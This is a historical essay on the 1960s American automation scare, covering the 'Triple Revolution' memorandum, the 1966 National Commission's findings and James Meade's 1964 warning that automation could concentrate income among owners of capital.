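# James Meade's 1964 warning and the American automation debate of the 1960s

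## The American automation scare and the "Triple Revolution" memorandum

Automation is production run by self-regulating machines. In the early 1960s many Americans came to believe it would put millions of people permanently out of work, while most economists in the federal government blamed unemployment on too little spending. The argument peaked between 1964, when a group of writers, academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution", and 1966, when a national commission on the subject reported. Also in 1964, the British economist James Meade published *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*. Meade feared that even if everybody had work, automation might cause most of a country's income to go to the few people who own its capital.

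Americans used the word "automation" loosely. It began in metalworking, where it meant mass-production machinery that ran largely by itself, and later spread to computers and to control devices that measure and correct their own performance. In a March 1964 report, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), the Labor Department defined automation as machines that monitor work as well as perform it, and warned that popular usage had turned the term into "a loose abstraction". The signers of the memorandum preferred "cybernation", by which they meant combining computers with automated, self-regulating machines. In *Cybernation and Human Rights*, one signer, the consulting economist Robert Theobald (1964), described interlocking systems that a few people at computers could control and that practically repaired themselves. He thought such systems were a break with the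 previous 150 years of mechanisation.

The job market made such talk believable. Unemployment averaged 3.1 percent in the Korean War boom years of 1951–53 and 4.3 percent in 1955–57, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Economic Report of the President* (1964). Two recessions followed, in 1957–58 and 1960–61. President Kennedy put the rate at 5.5 percent or more in each of five successive years, and noted that the economy had added fewer than half a million nonfarm jobs a year since 1957, compared with about 900,000 a year in the decade before. Output meanwhile reached new records. In 1963, the third year of an unbroken expansion, unemployment was still 5.7 percent, according to the Council's *Economic Report of the President* (1965). People feared what is now called jobless growth, in which output rises without a matching rise in employment.

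In 1961, Congress heard two competing explanations for unemployment in the same week. William McChesney Martin, chairman of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, argued that unemployment was largely "structural". Technology had changed, he held, and semiskilled and unskilled workers in farming, mining, transport and the factory trades no longer fitted the available jobs. He wanted training and warned that a massive stimulus would bring inflation. Walter Heller's Council of Economic Advisers, the president's own economists, blamed weak total demand. Total demand is all the spending on an economy's goods and services, and governments can raise or lower it through budgets and interest rates. Time's *The Economy* (1961) recounts that Kennedy called the officials in, and that Heller and Martin decided they differed only in emphasis.

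By January 1964 Congress was considering an $11 billion tax cut, which the Council of Economic Advisers supported with a comparison to 1929. Output per worker had almost doubled since then, but demand had nearly tripled, and employment had risen by half. If Americans had gone on buying only what they bought in 1929, 26 million workers could have produced it all, leaving two-thirds of the labour force without work. The Council saw no reason why demand and employment should stop growing, and doubted that structural unemployment had increased at all.

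### The argument of the memorandum

"The Triple Revolution" argued that neither training nor a tax cut would work. W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, and Theobald prepared the text, according to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*. The covering letter of 22 March 1964 carried 26 names, and the printed pamphlet added nine more. The signers included the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling, the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, Michael Harrington, who had written *The Other America*, the Detroit car worker James Boggs, the student radicals Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin, and Bayard Rustin, who had organised the March on Washington. The three revolutions were cybernation, nuclear weapons that had made wars unwinnable, and the worldwide demand for human rights. The group, which called itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution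 (1964), gave most of the text to cybernation.

"The Triple Revolution" argued that a computer joined to self-regulating equipment offers "almost unlimited productive capacity" and needs progressively less human labour. This need not cause poverty, since a country whose machines did all the work might be very comfortable. The trouble is that most people in an industrial economy get their share of the output through wages. That arrangement held up while men and machines competed for employment "on somewhat equal terms", because producing more meant hiring more people, who could then buy what the factories made.

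Once output can grow without more hiring, displaced workers fall back on unemployment insurance, social security or relief, and become what the committee called "minimum consumers". They still want goods that idle plants could make, but they can't afford them, so the goods aren't made. Other workers then lose their jobs and cut their spending too. Unused capacity and poverty therefore persist together in a country able to supply everyone's needs.

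The committee anticipated the objection, which an economist of Heller's school would make, that the government could replace the missing spending. It granted that Americans lacked schools, parks, decent cities and clean water, and that cybernation could help to pay for them and even abolish poverty. But it argued that the country had no adequate mechanism for turning those needs into purchasing power as long as a job remained the only major way to get an income. It estimated that national output had to rise by $30 billion a year just to keep unemployment from rising, and by a further $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level. Congress was balking at far smaller measures. Military and space budgets already absorbed a tenth of national output and directly supported 6 to 8 million jobs, with at least as many more depending on them indirectly, and Johnson had begun to trim some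 of that spending.

Ben Seligman, a trade-union researcher who signed the memorandum, estimated in Commentary's *Automation and the State* how many new jobs the economy needed each year. Output per hour of work had been rising by 3.6 percent a year. In a private labour force of 60 million, that meant 2.1 million new jobs a year just to keep unemployment from rising, and another 1.5 million for young people starting work. Seligman expected the tax cut to do little for miners, packinghouse workers or laid-off railwaymen, because their industries were mature and could meet the normal growth of their markets with fewer workers. Theobald had gone further in a 1963 essay, quoted in vanden Heuvel's *This Week in 'Nation' History* (2013): "No conceivable rate of economic growth will avoid this result."

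The dispute with the Council was narrower than the rhetoric suggests. Both sides wanted to give people more purchasing power, and a guaranteed income would itself have raised total demand. But the Council expected the new demand to put the unemployed back to work, while the committee expected machines to meet an increasing share of it.

### The evidence

"The Triple Revolution" offered many facts as evidence, starting with productivity, which rose by an average of more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, well above both the historical and the postwar average. It dated the first visible upsurge of cybernation to 1960.

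Three years were too few to establish a trend. The Labor Department's figure for productivity growth over the period was similar, at 3.6 percent a year, but the department pointed out that productivity had grown by 4.3 percent a year in 1947–50, and that the recent rate fell to 3.1 percent, barely above the postwar average of 3.0, if one began counting in 1958. Recoveries also raise productivity growth temporarily, because firms keep more staff than they need through a slump and can produce more for a while without hiring when orders return. After allowing for this and for the age of equipment, the Council found that recent gains were either about normal or up to one percentage point above normal, depending on the method. It did not rule out a real acceleration that was not yet visible.

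The committee did not use the better evidence that productivity growth was accelerating. Walter Reuther, a vice-president of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, had told the same Senate subcommittee in May 1963 that underlying productivity growth had risen from 0.9 percent a year in 1909 to about 4 percent, and that repeated recessions had lately hidden the rise. A trend over half a century deserves more weight than three years of recovery. But Reuther also testified that productivity had grown faster in 1947–53, a time of relatively full employment, than in the slack years that followed, which makes it harder to argue that fast productivity growth leads to mass unemployment.

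The unemployment figures were sound but incomplete. The official rate had stayed at or above 5.5 percent throughout the decade, with the teenage rate at around 15 percent. The committee added that the count missed people who had given up looking for work, and that nearly 4 percent of the labour force in 1962 had wanted full-time work but found only part-time. It estimated that more than 8 million people wanted jobs, compared with the official 4 million, but did not show how it reached that total.

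The Council also accepted that hidden unemployment existed, allowing for people who would start looking for work once jobs became plentiful, and put the shortfall at two million jobs or more. If these people came back when hiring picked up, weak demand had kept them out. But the committee called their withdrawal "largely irreversible". For older workers it gave a concrete reason, which was that a man who had "retired" could not take a job without affecting his social security. For the young it offered little more than a description of their discouragement.

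Its most quoted statistic was that private industry had provided only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 "through its own efforts". The committee also wrote that job creation in the private sector had almost entirely ceased except in services. Seligman's article shows how narrow the 200,000 figure was. He divided a similar total, for 1957 to 1963, by source: 46 percent of the jobs were in government itself, 19 percent came from government procurement, 16 percent came from nonprofit institutions, and private demand accounted for the rest, with 14 percent part-time and 5 percent full-time. The 200,000 included only the full-time jobs from private demand, leaving out about 600,000 part-time jobs and about 800,000 that depended on government orders.

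The public sector did do most of the hiring. Kennedy had counted nearly two-thirds of the new jobs in state and local government alone. But the period included two recessions, when private firms would be expected to hire least, with or without automation. In his manpower message of March 1964, Johnson said that farming, railways, mining and some factories were releasing workers while services, trade and local government took on others. Machines were displacing people from particular industries, but one could not conclude from the job figures that they were displacing people from the economy as a whole.

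The other evidence was weaker still. The committee reported that a durable machine might cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. But the Council had found thousands of uses where automation was technically possible and did not pay, because the equipment was expensive, inflexible or suited only to long production runs. As evidence of a "permanently depressed class", the committee noted that the poorest fifth of Americans received 4.9 percent of total income in 1944 and 4.7 percent in 1963. It is shameful that the share stayed so low, but it was that low long before the upsurge of 1960.

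### Black unemployment and the promise of jobs

The committee wrote that Black Americans were the hardest hit of the groups "being exiled from the economy by cybernation". Their unemployment rate was regularly more than twice that of whites, and among Black teenagers it was about 30 percent. The March on Washington had demanded jobs as well as freedom, but the committee called promising those jobs "a cruel and dangerous hoax", because paid work was disappearing even for the white workers who already had it. On this view, the civil rights movement could win its demands only if the country changed how it distributed income.

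The committee's figures fit this argument imperfectly. The committee stressed that the two-to-one gap held at every level of education and in every occupation. If machines were mainly taking the work of people without schooling, the gap ought to narrow among the educated. A gap of the same size everywhere looks more like discrimination by employers, which a guaranteed income would soften but not end. The committee had a stronger case when it warned that the people employers hired last would suffer first from any shortage of jobs, whatever its cause.

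### Income as a right, and a programme for the transition

Because the committee believed the link between jobs and incomes had broken, its central proposal was that government make "an unqualified commitment" to give every individual and family an adequate income "as a matter of right", whether or not they worked. This guaranteed income would replace what the signers called a patchwork of welfare measures, from unemployment insurance to relief. They did not say how large the income should be or estimate its cost. They did suggest what people might do with their time, putting teaching and learning first among the activities that "relate people to people rather than people to things".

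Since the change would take years, most of the signers also backed a programme for the transition:

- training for an additional 100,000 teachers a year;
- public works such as dams, ports and pollution control, at $2 billion a year or more;
- 700,000 to 1,000,000 low-cost homes a year;
- rapid transit, a public power system using coal from distressed areas, and new uses for old military bases;
- government licensing to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation.

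Democratically controlled planning agencies at every level of government were to direct the whole program. The committee estimated that public works would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs for each $1 billion spent, so the $2 billion would have employed at most 400,000 people, or 5% of the 8 million it believed wanted work. It admitted that it would be deceptive to present such activities as likely to produce full employment.

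In a footnote, Theobald and Boggs dissented even from the transitional programme. They argued that machines would also take the new openings in conventional work, while people turned to new forms of "work" and "leisure", and they thought the proposals suited the old economy of scarcity. Their position was more consistent with the committee's own account of machinery, which implied that bulldozers would build the proposed dams. Myrdal signed "in broad agreement with this Statement, though not entirely so", and did not specify where he differed.

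The committee proposed much less on capital. It wanted to revise taxes substantially to redistribute income, and to use an excess profits tax more widely. It also wanted unions to have a say in investing their "huge pension and welfare funds", and to judge investments by the social use of the enterprise. The tax would take a share of profits after the owners had earned them, and the pension clause would give unions influence over savings that already belonged to workers with jobs. Neither measure would make displaced workers owners of capital. The signers observed that machines were absorbing "an increasing proportion of resources" and that wealth produced by machines "is still wealth", but they had no plan to spread ownership of the machines.

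### Replies

Lee White, an assistant special counsel to the president, replied for the White House on 6 April. He thanked Ferry for the committee's "completely fresh look" and listed what Johnson was already doing: the war on poverty, a committee on the economic effects of disarmament, and a request to Congress for a commission on technological change, which reported in 1966. The signers had already described these measures in their covering letter as tactics that "seem bound to fall short".

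The press paid more attention, most of it hostile. The philosopher Robert Cunningham, who attacked the memorandum in *Modern Age* about a year later, counted more than five hundred newspapers and magazines that had taken it up. The *New York Herald Tribune* titled its editorial "Just Roll Around Heaven All Day", and the *Chicago Tribune* titled its own "The More Abundant Hell". Cunningham's objections were more careful. He argued that scarcity would survive cybernation because families whose income rose from $7,000 to $50,000 would still want things they could not afford. He also argued that machines cost money, citing an estimate of $2.5 trillion to fully automate American manufacturing, when manufacturers were spending about $15 billion a year on new plant and equipment. Even if 50 million free robots appeared, he argued, there would still be work that people wanted done, and the displaced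 would face "a monstrous task of job reallocation" but not permanent unemployment.

This is a strong answer to the claim that work will run out, but a weak answer to the question of what the work will pay. Cunningham himself quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that labour competing with automatic machines must accept the economic conditions of slave labour, and he gave no reason to expect wages to hold up once the robots arrived.

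Two replies from 1964 addressed ownership, which the committee had passed over. Marxists writing in Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* accepted the committee's analysis but mocked its faith in planning agencies, since they did not expect institutions that served the ruling class to act against it. They foresaw an oligarchy "still astride the means of production" that would decide the terms on which everyone else might survive. They hoped, more vaguely, for a productive system so automatic that, like the air, it would need no owner.

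Life's editorial *Machine Wants Our Jobs, Let's Buy It* (14 August 1964) rejected the guaranteed income as a leap into socialism and offered what it called an obvious capitalist solution. It argued that the government, which had given land to settlers a century earlier, could now use taxes and other policies to make workers the owners of industry, so that they could live on dividends as their wages fell. It mentioned a scheme by Louis Kelso and Mortimer Adler for guaranteed bank loans to buy new shares. With the business boom well into its fourth year, however, it judged the whole problem "fortunately academic, at least for the time being".

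## The National Commission's answer, and why the scare faded

Five days after *Life* called the problem academic, President Johnson signed a law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study it. He appointed the members in December 1964. They met two days a month from January and delivered their report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. Howard Bowen, an economist and president of the University of Iowa, chaired the group of fourteen. Robert Solow of MIT was the only other economist. The rest included the sociologist Daniel Bell, the union leaders Walter Reuther, Joseph Beirne and Albert Hayes, Whitney Young of the National Urban League, and several businessmen. One of the businessmen, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, dissociated himself from every recommendation involving computers because his company sold them.

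Congress had asked only about the next ten years, and Bowen wrote that the members had not tried to deal with the distant future. They thought they could see ten years ahead because inventions take so long to reach the market. Frank Lynn, who studied 20 major innovations for the commission, found that after the Second World War it took about nine years to recognise the commercial potential of a discovery and another five to bring out a product. Before the First World War the two steps had taken 37 years. Even at the faster pace, whatever was going to change the economy by 1975 was probably already visible in 1965, which made a ten-year forecast reasonable but gave no basis for a forty-year one.

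Within that limit, the members rejected the idea that the country faced "a glut of productivity" that would make jobs obsolete. Output per hour in the private economy had risen by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Farming accounted for much of the acceleration; outside agriculture, the rate had risen from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. The members found no sharp break in technical progress and expected none in the next decade, but they did not think this justified complacency. At 3 percent a year, output per hour doubles in about 24 years, little more than half a working life.

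### The arithmetic of unemployment

The commission's main argument starts from a piece of accounting. Output equals the number of people at work, times the hours each of them works, times output per hour. Employment therefore grows at the rate of output growth, less the growth of productivity, plus the rate at which working hours fall. Unemployment comes down only if employment grows faster than the labour force, which means that:

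output growth must exceed productivity growth + labour force growth − the rate at which hours fall.

The commission expected output per hour in the whole economy, including government, to rise by about 2.8 percent a year over the coming decade, and the labour force to grow by 1.9 percent a year. Hours per worker had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. Output therefore had to grow by about 4.3 or 4.4 percent a year (2.8 plus 1.9, minus the fall in hours) to keep unemployment from rising. The American economy had seldom kept up more than 3.5 percent for long.

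The same rule fitted the past. Output grew by only 2.4 percent a year from 1953 to 1960, and unemployment rose. From 1960 to 1965 output grew by about 4.6 percent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent. The members calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising after 1953. By their formula, output per hour was therefore rising by less than 2 percent a year in that period, well below the postwar trend. That slow growth fits poorly with their statement that productivity had grown unusually fast in the late 1950s, but it supports their case, since unemployment rose even though productivity was growing slowly.

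This kind of accounting can't show by itself that weak demand was to blame. Whenever unemployment rises, it is true both that output grew too slowly and that productivity grew too fast. Bell, writing in The New York Review of Books in August 1965, estimated that productivity growth of 3 percent meant the economy had to create two million jobs a year just to keep pace. Seligman had used almost the same figure to argue that a tax cut would not be enough. They disagreed about whether a government could make output grow fast enough, and whether employers would then hire people or buy machines.

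The tax cut of 1964 tested both. Unemployment fell from 5.4 percent early that year to 4.0 percent as the commission finished its work, and employment rose by about 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965, compared with an average of 1.1 million a year since 1960. Theobald had written that no conceivable rate of growth would prevent mass unemployment, but an ordinary boom was reducing unemployment. The commission's members concluded that the high unemployment of the previous decade had been "the consequence of passive public policy".

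### Jobs, work and the hiring queue

"Technology eliminates jobs, not work," the commission wrote. A machine can eliminate a particular person's job, but people still want plenty of other things done, and employers will hire somebody to do them if there is money to pay for it. The claim therefore holds only if purchasing power grows along with productive capacity. Otherwise, the labour that machines release goes to waste.

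Farming showed how hard the loss of particular jobs could be. Farm productivity rose by 5.7 percent a year while output rose by only 1.4 percent, so the number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Many of those who left, the commission wrote, "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". Productivity in the private economy as a whole rose by about 81 percent between 1947 and 1965, but total employment still grew by nearly 22 percent.

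To explain who ended up without work, the members compared the labour market to a shape-up, the dockside practice in which men lined up and a foreman picked the day's crew. Employers start with the people they find most attractive and hire only as many as they need to fill their orders, so total demand determines how far back in the queue hiring goes. Schooling, skill, age and race all affect a person's place in the queue. Training can move someone forward, but if the number of jobs stays the same, it moves someone else back.

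The unemployment figures for 1965 fitted this picture. The rate fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among workers with at most eight years of schooling, from 4.8 to 4.1 percent among those with only a high school education, and from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates. Workers with the least schooling thus gained most from the boom, when they should have gained least if new machinery had put the available jobs beyond their reach. Bell also drew support from 1964 lectures in which Solow reported that regional differences in unemployment did not widen between 1950 and 1960, and that the unskilled did not make up a growing share of the unemployed.

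One good year could show that employers would hire unskilled workers when they ran short of others, but not what those workers would earn or for how long. The commission wrote that it had "no confident answer" to whether technology would eventually strand the poorly educated. Akst (2013), in *Automation Anxiety*, cites a calculation by the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney that the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 percent after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 percent for men without a high school diploma. Many of these men had dropped out of the labour force. Akst blames some combination of trade and technology, along with more competition for jobs.

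Black workers stood near the back of the hiring queue, partly because of worse schooling and partly, the commission said, because of direct discrimination. It calculated that if nonwhite workers kept their 1964 share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate. Even if they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, their rate would be about two and a half times the national rate. The members wrote that a strong economy was necessary for Black progress but probably not enough.

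### Remedies and disagreements

For most workers, the commission relied on total demand, and it urged the government to use taxes and spending to bring unemployment down to 3.5 percent or less by the beginning of 1967. For those at the back of the hiring queue, whom employers would still pass over, it proposed a five-year programme of public service jobs in places such as hospitals, schools and parks, starting with $2 billion for about 500,000 full-time posts. The commission thought such services could eventually use 5.3 million people with fairly low skills. "The Triple Revolution" had also proposed spending $2 billion, but on public works.

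The third remedy was an income floor. Existing welfare payments reached fewer than a quarter of the 35 million Americans in poverty, and in principle a family on welfare lost a dollar of benefit for every dollar it earned. The commission asked Congress to study a "minimum income allowance", also known as a negative income tax. Families below a set income would receive money from the Treasury instead of paying tax, and each extra dollar they earned would reduce the payment by less than a dollar, so working would still raise their income. Cost estimates ran from $2 billion a year to more than $20 billion, depending on how high Congress set the floor. The cheapest version would have paid families 14 percent of the tax exemptions and deductions they were too poor to use. For a family of five with an income of $500, that comes to a little over $400 a year.

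This resembles the guaranteed income in the memorandum, but the commission's reasoning was very different. It believed that nearly everyone should earn a living and wanted to. It meant the floor mainly for people who could not earn a living, such as the old, the disabled and families without a breadwinner, and it gave its motive as "economic progress, not fear of technological change". The memorandum's signers had wanted an income for everyone because they expected jobs to disappear.

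The labour members, Beirne, Hayes and Reuther, signed the report with regrets. Joined by Young and Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, they accepted most of the analysis but wrote that it lacked "the tone of urgency" that the subject required. They agreed that the problems of the next decade had economic solutions, but thought the obstacles were political. Two of the businessmen, Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty, complained that the report understated the benefits of technology. Johnson had specifically asked for the commission's views on shorter working hours, which many unions favoured, but the members could not agree and decided that publishing their differences would achieve nothing.

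The commission discussed profits and property mainly in relation to job security. It observed that profit-sharing was spreading, chiefly among non-union employers and usually for salaried staff only, and that it could build up employees' equity in a successful firm faster than a pension, though with less security. It favoured safer pension plans. It also passed on to the Treasury a proposal from the car workers' union that each firm should put half of its investment tax credit into a fund for the workers it displaced, with any unspent money returned to the firm after five years. The members calculated that twenty years of rising productivity could allow either an 82 percent rise in average earnings per head or a 22-hour week. These figures were averages, and the calculation did not determine how the gains would be divided between wages and profits.

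A reviewer in The New York Review of Books attacked this omission in December 1966 with a fable about horses. A commission on horse employment meeting in 1907 would have seen that the number of working horses and the oats per horse had been rising for decades, and would have advised the government to keep up demand. Then cars, trucks and tractors arrived, and no amount of deficit spending could have saved the horses' jobs. Any horse that owned shares or real estate would have prospered. The reviewer thought the real issue was how national income is divided between people who work for hire and people who own capital, and wrote that "none of this" came up in the report.

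The fable shows that a long record of rising employment is a safe guide to the future only until machines can do most of what the workers in question can do. It is not evidence that machines will replace people as they replaced horses, because displaced farmhands, unlike horses, could learn other trades.

### Why the scare faded

The simplest explanation is that people found jobs. Unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent by February 1966 (Conversable Economist, 2014), and the official annual average was 3.5 percent in 1969. It's harder to say how much of the improvement came from the tax cut and how much from the war in Vietnam.

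The timing suggests that the first part of the fall owed more to the tax cut than to the war. Unemployment had already reached 4.1 percent at the end of 1965, when the military build-up was only a few months old, and Bowen credited the tax cut and other fiscal measures. Some of the improvement might have come anyway, because the expansion had begun in 1961. From 1966 the war added to demand, and the draft took young men out of the civilian labour force. The armed forces grew from about 2.7 million in 1965 to about 3.5 million in 1968. Even if all the additional servicemen would otherwise have been unemployed, the 1968 rate would have been around 4.6 percent instead of 3.6, still lower than in 1964, so the draft alone cannot explain the fall.

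War orders were still a form of demand, and employers hired workers to meet them. In his 1965 article, Bell had quoted an economist who asked whether anyone believed unemployment would persist through another war like Korea. Unemployment did not persist, which counts against the memorandum's claim that machines would meet most of any new demand. Its signers made a stronger case in doubting that Congress would ever spend enough for peaceful purposes. The commission partly shared that worry, and hoped the country would never show its neighbours "wartime prosperity yielding to peacetime unemployment".

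Press opinion had begun to turn before the war could have had much effect. In January 1965, with unemployment still close to 5 percent, *Look*, *Fortune* and the *New York Times* published reassuring articles within days of one another, and *Dissent*'s "Notebook" complained of a "counterattack" full of distortions. Some of the reassurance rested on facts about automation. Charles Silberman reported in *Fortune* that after ten years of commercial computing no major American industry had a fully automated process. Bell, in *The New York Review of Books*, cited a survey of 1,325,000 federal employees, which found that computers had displaced 1,628 people over three years and that only about 2 percent of them had lost their jobs. Bell acknowledged that the federal government was growing quickly, which made the adjustment easy.

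The economist Robert Heilbroner, who had signed the memorandum, shifted his position as the job figures improved. In the first issue of *The Public Interest*, in 1965, he warned that machines were taking over office workers' sorting, filing and calculating skills and gradually making human labour redundant. Solow had already considered such a prospect in a 1962 article, excerpted in *52 Years Ago* (2014). He did not expect mass unemployment even if the prophets of a second industrial revolution were right, though he also rejected the Pollyanna view. By March 1966, in a review of *The Shape of Automation* by the social scientist Herbert Simon, Heilbroner was using the recent employment figures against Theobald.

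Heilbroner's remaining argument was about the long run. He thought there was a limit to how much people would want to buy, and therefore to how many workers would be needed. If incomes grew by 3 percent a year, the average family would receive $224,000 a year after a century, and he could not imagine it spending that much unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium". Simon replied in The New York Review of Books that after half a century of rapid technical advance, unemployment was below 4 percent and falling. He trusted people to find reasonable ways to spend the money, and said that the problems of his own generation and the next were problems of scarcity. By then the two men disagreed mostly about how far ahead to look. Heilbroner granted, in words a reader quoted back to the Review, that the long run was still a long way off.

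Simon has been right so far about people's capacity to spend, but, as Akst points out, he was too optimistic about their incomes. His forecast for average family income in 2006 comes to more than $200,000 in 2013 dollars. Akst remarks that nobody at the time foresaw the stagnation of middle-class incomes.

Other worries also replaced the fear of automation. According to the commission, about half of the Americans in poverty in 1963 lived in families whose breadwinner had a full-time job, so fighting poverty meant addressing low pay and poor schooling as well as unemployment. Inflation passed 5 percent in 1969. The government was trying to restrain spending and employers were complaining of labour shortages, so there was little reason to fear that work would disappear.

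Productivity growth fell by about half after 1973. This came too late to explain why the scare faded, but it helps to explain why the scare did not return in 1975, when unemployment reached 8.5 percent. Few people could blame machines for unemployment when output per hour was barely rising. The commission had projected that 88.7 million people would be at work that year, assuming 3 percent unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded about 85.8 million, but its count, unlike the projection, left out workers aged 14 and 15, so the true gap was smaller. The labour force had grown faster than the projection implied, but the commission had wrongly assumed that neither the public nor its officials would again allow demand to grow too slowly.

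Akst writes that Americans mostly blamed Japanese imports for the troubles of the 1970s and 1980s. A later National Academies panel argued that in an economy open to trade, the country needed to adopt new technology faster to protect jobs and pay. The matter seemed closed among economists. Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now* quotes Lawrence Summers recalling that when he was a student at MIT in the 1970s, the debate seemed to set "smart people" like Solow against "stupid people" who thought technical progress would reduce employment.

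The fear later returned. Mokyr (2022), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, observes that worries about technology have often appeared when growth slows, which fits both the weak economy around 1960 and the deep recession of 1982. In September of that year, Levitan and Johnson (1982), in *The future of work*, described a new wave of predictions, this time about the microprocessor. They thought cheap microprocessors had removed the obstacles of cost and inflexibility that the Council of Economic Advisers had pointed to in the 1960s.

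## Meade's warning: full employment with most income going to owners

Unlike the fear about jobs that returned in 1982, James Meade's warning was about incomes, and it would apply even if nobody were out of work. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, a short book that grew out of lectures in Stockholm in May 1964, Meade (1964) named four aims of economic policy: full employment, an efficient use of resources, a fair distribution of income and wealth, and enough saving for the future. He assumed that governments would secure full employment, and asked whether an economy could then be both efficient and fair.

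The fall in American unemployment after 1964 showed that a government could bring about the full employment Meade assumed, but it does not test his warning that most income could still go to owners. Judging that warning requires looking at wages, labour's share of income, and who owns the property that earns the rest.

Meade took up economics because he thought the mass unemployment of interwar Britain was "both stupid and wicked", according to Atkinson and Weale's *James Edward Meade* (2000). During the Second World War he wrote the first draft of the White Paper on which British governments of both parties based their full-employment policy until 1976. In 1964 he had some reason to think economists knew how to deal with weak total demand.

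### Why an efficient wage can be a low one

Meade's problem arises because the wage both guides how much labour employers use and gives workers their income. He argued that, for efficiency, the wage should equal the marginal product of labour, the extra output gained by employing a little more of it. If the wage is higher, employers turn away people who could have produced something useful. But the country's available income depends on the average product, total output divided by the number of workers, which can rise while the marginal product stays the same.

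Suppose 100 people working with a given set of machines produce goods worth £10,000 a week, and one more worker would add £40. No employer will pay that worker more than £40, and if the workers are interchangeable, competition brings everyone's wage to about the same level. Total wages come to about £4,000, and the owners of the machines get the other £6,000. Now suppose better machines double output to £20,000, but an extra worker still adds only £40. Output per worker has doubled, wages have not changed, and labour's share has dropped from 40 to 20 percent.

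Meade had seen the problem in an extreme form in Mauritius, where sugar made up 99 percent of exports. Rich estate owners, mainly of French origin, held most of the best land, and much poorer laborers, mainly of Indian origin, worked it. After the island eliminated malaria in 1946–47, the annual death rate fell from about 44 to 14 per thousand people, while the birth rate stayed the same. Meade calculated that the working population would grow by half in 15 years.

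Low wages would have helped employ these people. The estates would have weeded the cane by hand instead of buying herbicides, and dockers would have kept carrying sugar aboard in bags, which saved the cost of a deeper harbour and automatic loading equipment. The island might also have competed in tea, which needs more labour per acre than sugar. Instead, unions raised wages in the sugar industry by about 45 percent between 1956 and 1959, while the cost of living stayed constant. Meade thought this natural, since the estates were making very good profits, but he expected it to reduce employment and slow the island's development. In a country so crowded that one more worker would add nothing to output, the efficient wage would be zero, and the owners of property would receive the entire national income.

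### A wealthy edition of Mauritius

Mauritius had too many workers for its land and capital. Meade feared that automation could have a similar effect in Britain by reducing the number of workers each new machine needs. He took automation to mean rapid technical progress with a marked bias towards saving labour. Every year old machines wear out and release their workers, and the labour force grows. If the new machines don't need all the released and additional workers, the rest have to find jobs on machinery that firms had considered obsolete, or in work that needs no machinery, such as domestic service. Real wages might have to fall before anyone would hire them. In a milder case, wages do not fall, but output per head rises faster than the marginal product of labour, and owners take an ever-increasing share of output.

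Meade wrote that if this went far enough, the country would become "a wealthy edition of Mauritius". A small workforce would run the automated industries, and everyone else would compete for badly paid work, much of it serving a few multi-millionaires as "butlers, footmen, kitchen maids, and other hangers-on". He found the prospect hideous. He complained that most writers on automation asked what people would do with their leisure once an hour or two of work a day could supply their wants. Those writers had assumed that the people with the leisure would also receive the output.

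Meade presented this as a possibility, not a prediction. He wrote that it was "possible, though not certain" that automation would make the existing problem worse, and he introduced the servants with the word "suppose". He was much more definite about the existing problem, the very unequal distribution of property.

### The arithmetic of concentration

Meade used a simple formula to show how much labour's share matters. For any group of people with high incomes, such as the richest 5 percent:

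i = p(1 − q) + lq

Here q is the share of personal income that comes from work, and 1 − q is the share that comes from property. The group receives a share p of property income, a share l of earnings, and a share i of all personal income.

For Britain in 1959, Meade estimated that the 5 percent of people with the highest incomes received 66 percent of property income and 17 percent of earnings. If earnings make up 85 percent of all income, this group's share of the total is 0.66 × 15 plus 0.17 × 85, or about 24 percent. If automation lowers earnings to 75 percent of income and nothing else changes, the group's share rises to 0.66 × 25 plus 0.17 × 75, or about 29 percent. If earnings fell to nothing, as in the most extreme version of the Mauritius example, the group would receive 66 percent of all income.

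The share of income going to the other 95 percent of people would fall from about 76 to 71 percent. They would still have more income than before if total income grew by more than about 7 percent over the same period, which takes a little over two years at 3 percent a year. A falling labour share makes most people poorer only if it falls fast or growth is slow.

The estimate of 85 percent was rough. Property made up only 7 percent of the personal income declared for tax, but the tax figures left out much of what owners gained, including profits that companies kept and the benefit of living in one's own house. Meade's corrections raised property's share to about 16 percent. He also pointed out that part of what a trained person earns is a return on the money spent on training, so some income from capital was counted as earnings.

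Meade's figures show that the wealthiest 5 percent owned 75 percent of personal wealth in 1960, down from 87 percent just before the First World War. The 75 percent cannot replace the 66 percent in the formula, because the 66 percent is the share of property income going to people with the highest total incomes, some of whom had large salaries and little property.

In Meade's account, saving could either narrow or widen inequality in property. He wrote the yearly growth rate of a person's property as S(E + VK)/K, where K is the property, V the rate of return on it, E the person's earnings and S the proportion of income saved. Earnings work towards equality, because someone with very little property can double it quickly by saving out of wages, while a multi-millionaire's earnings are negligible compared with the fortune. But large properties in Britain earned higher returns than small ones,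 and people with higher incomes could save a larger share. Meade described such tendencies with a phrase of Gunnar Myrdal's, "Circular and Cumulative Causation". Myrdal had signed "The Triple Revolution" two months before the Stockholm lectures, but Meade cites him only for this principle and does not mention the American automation debate in any of the book's 32 notes.

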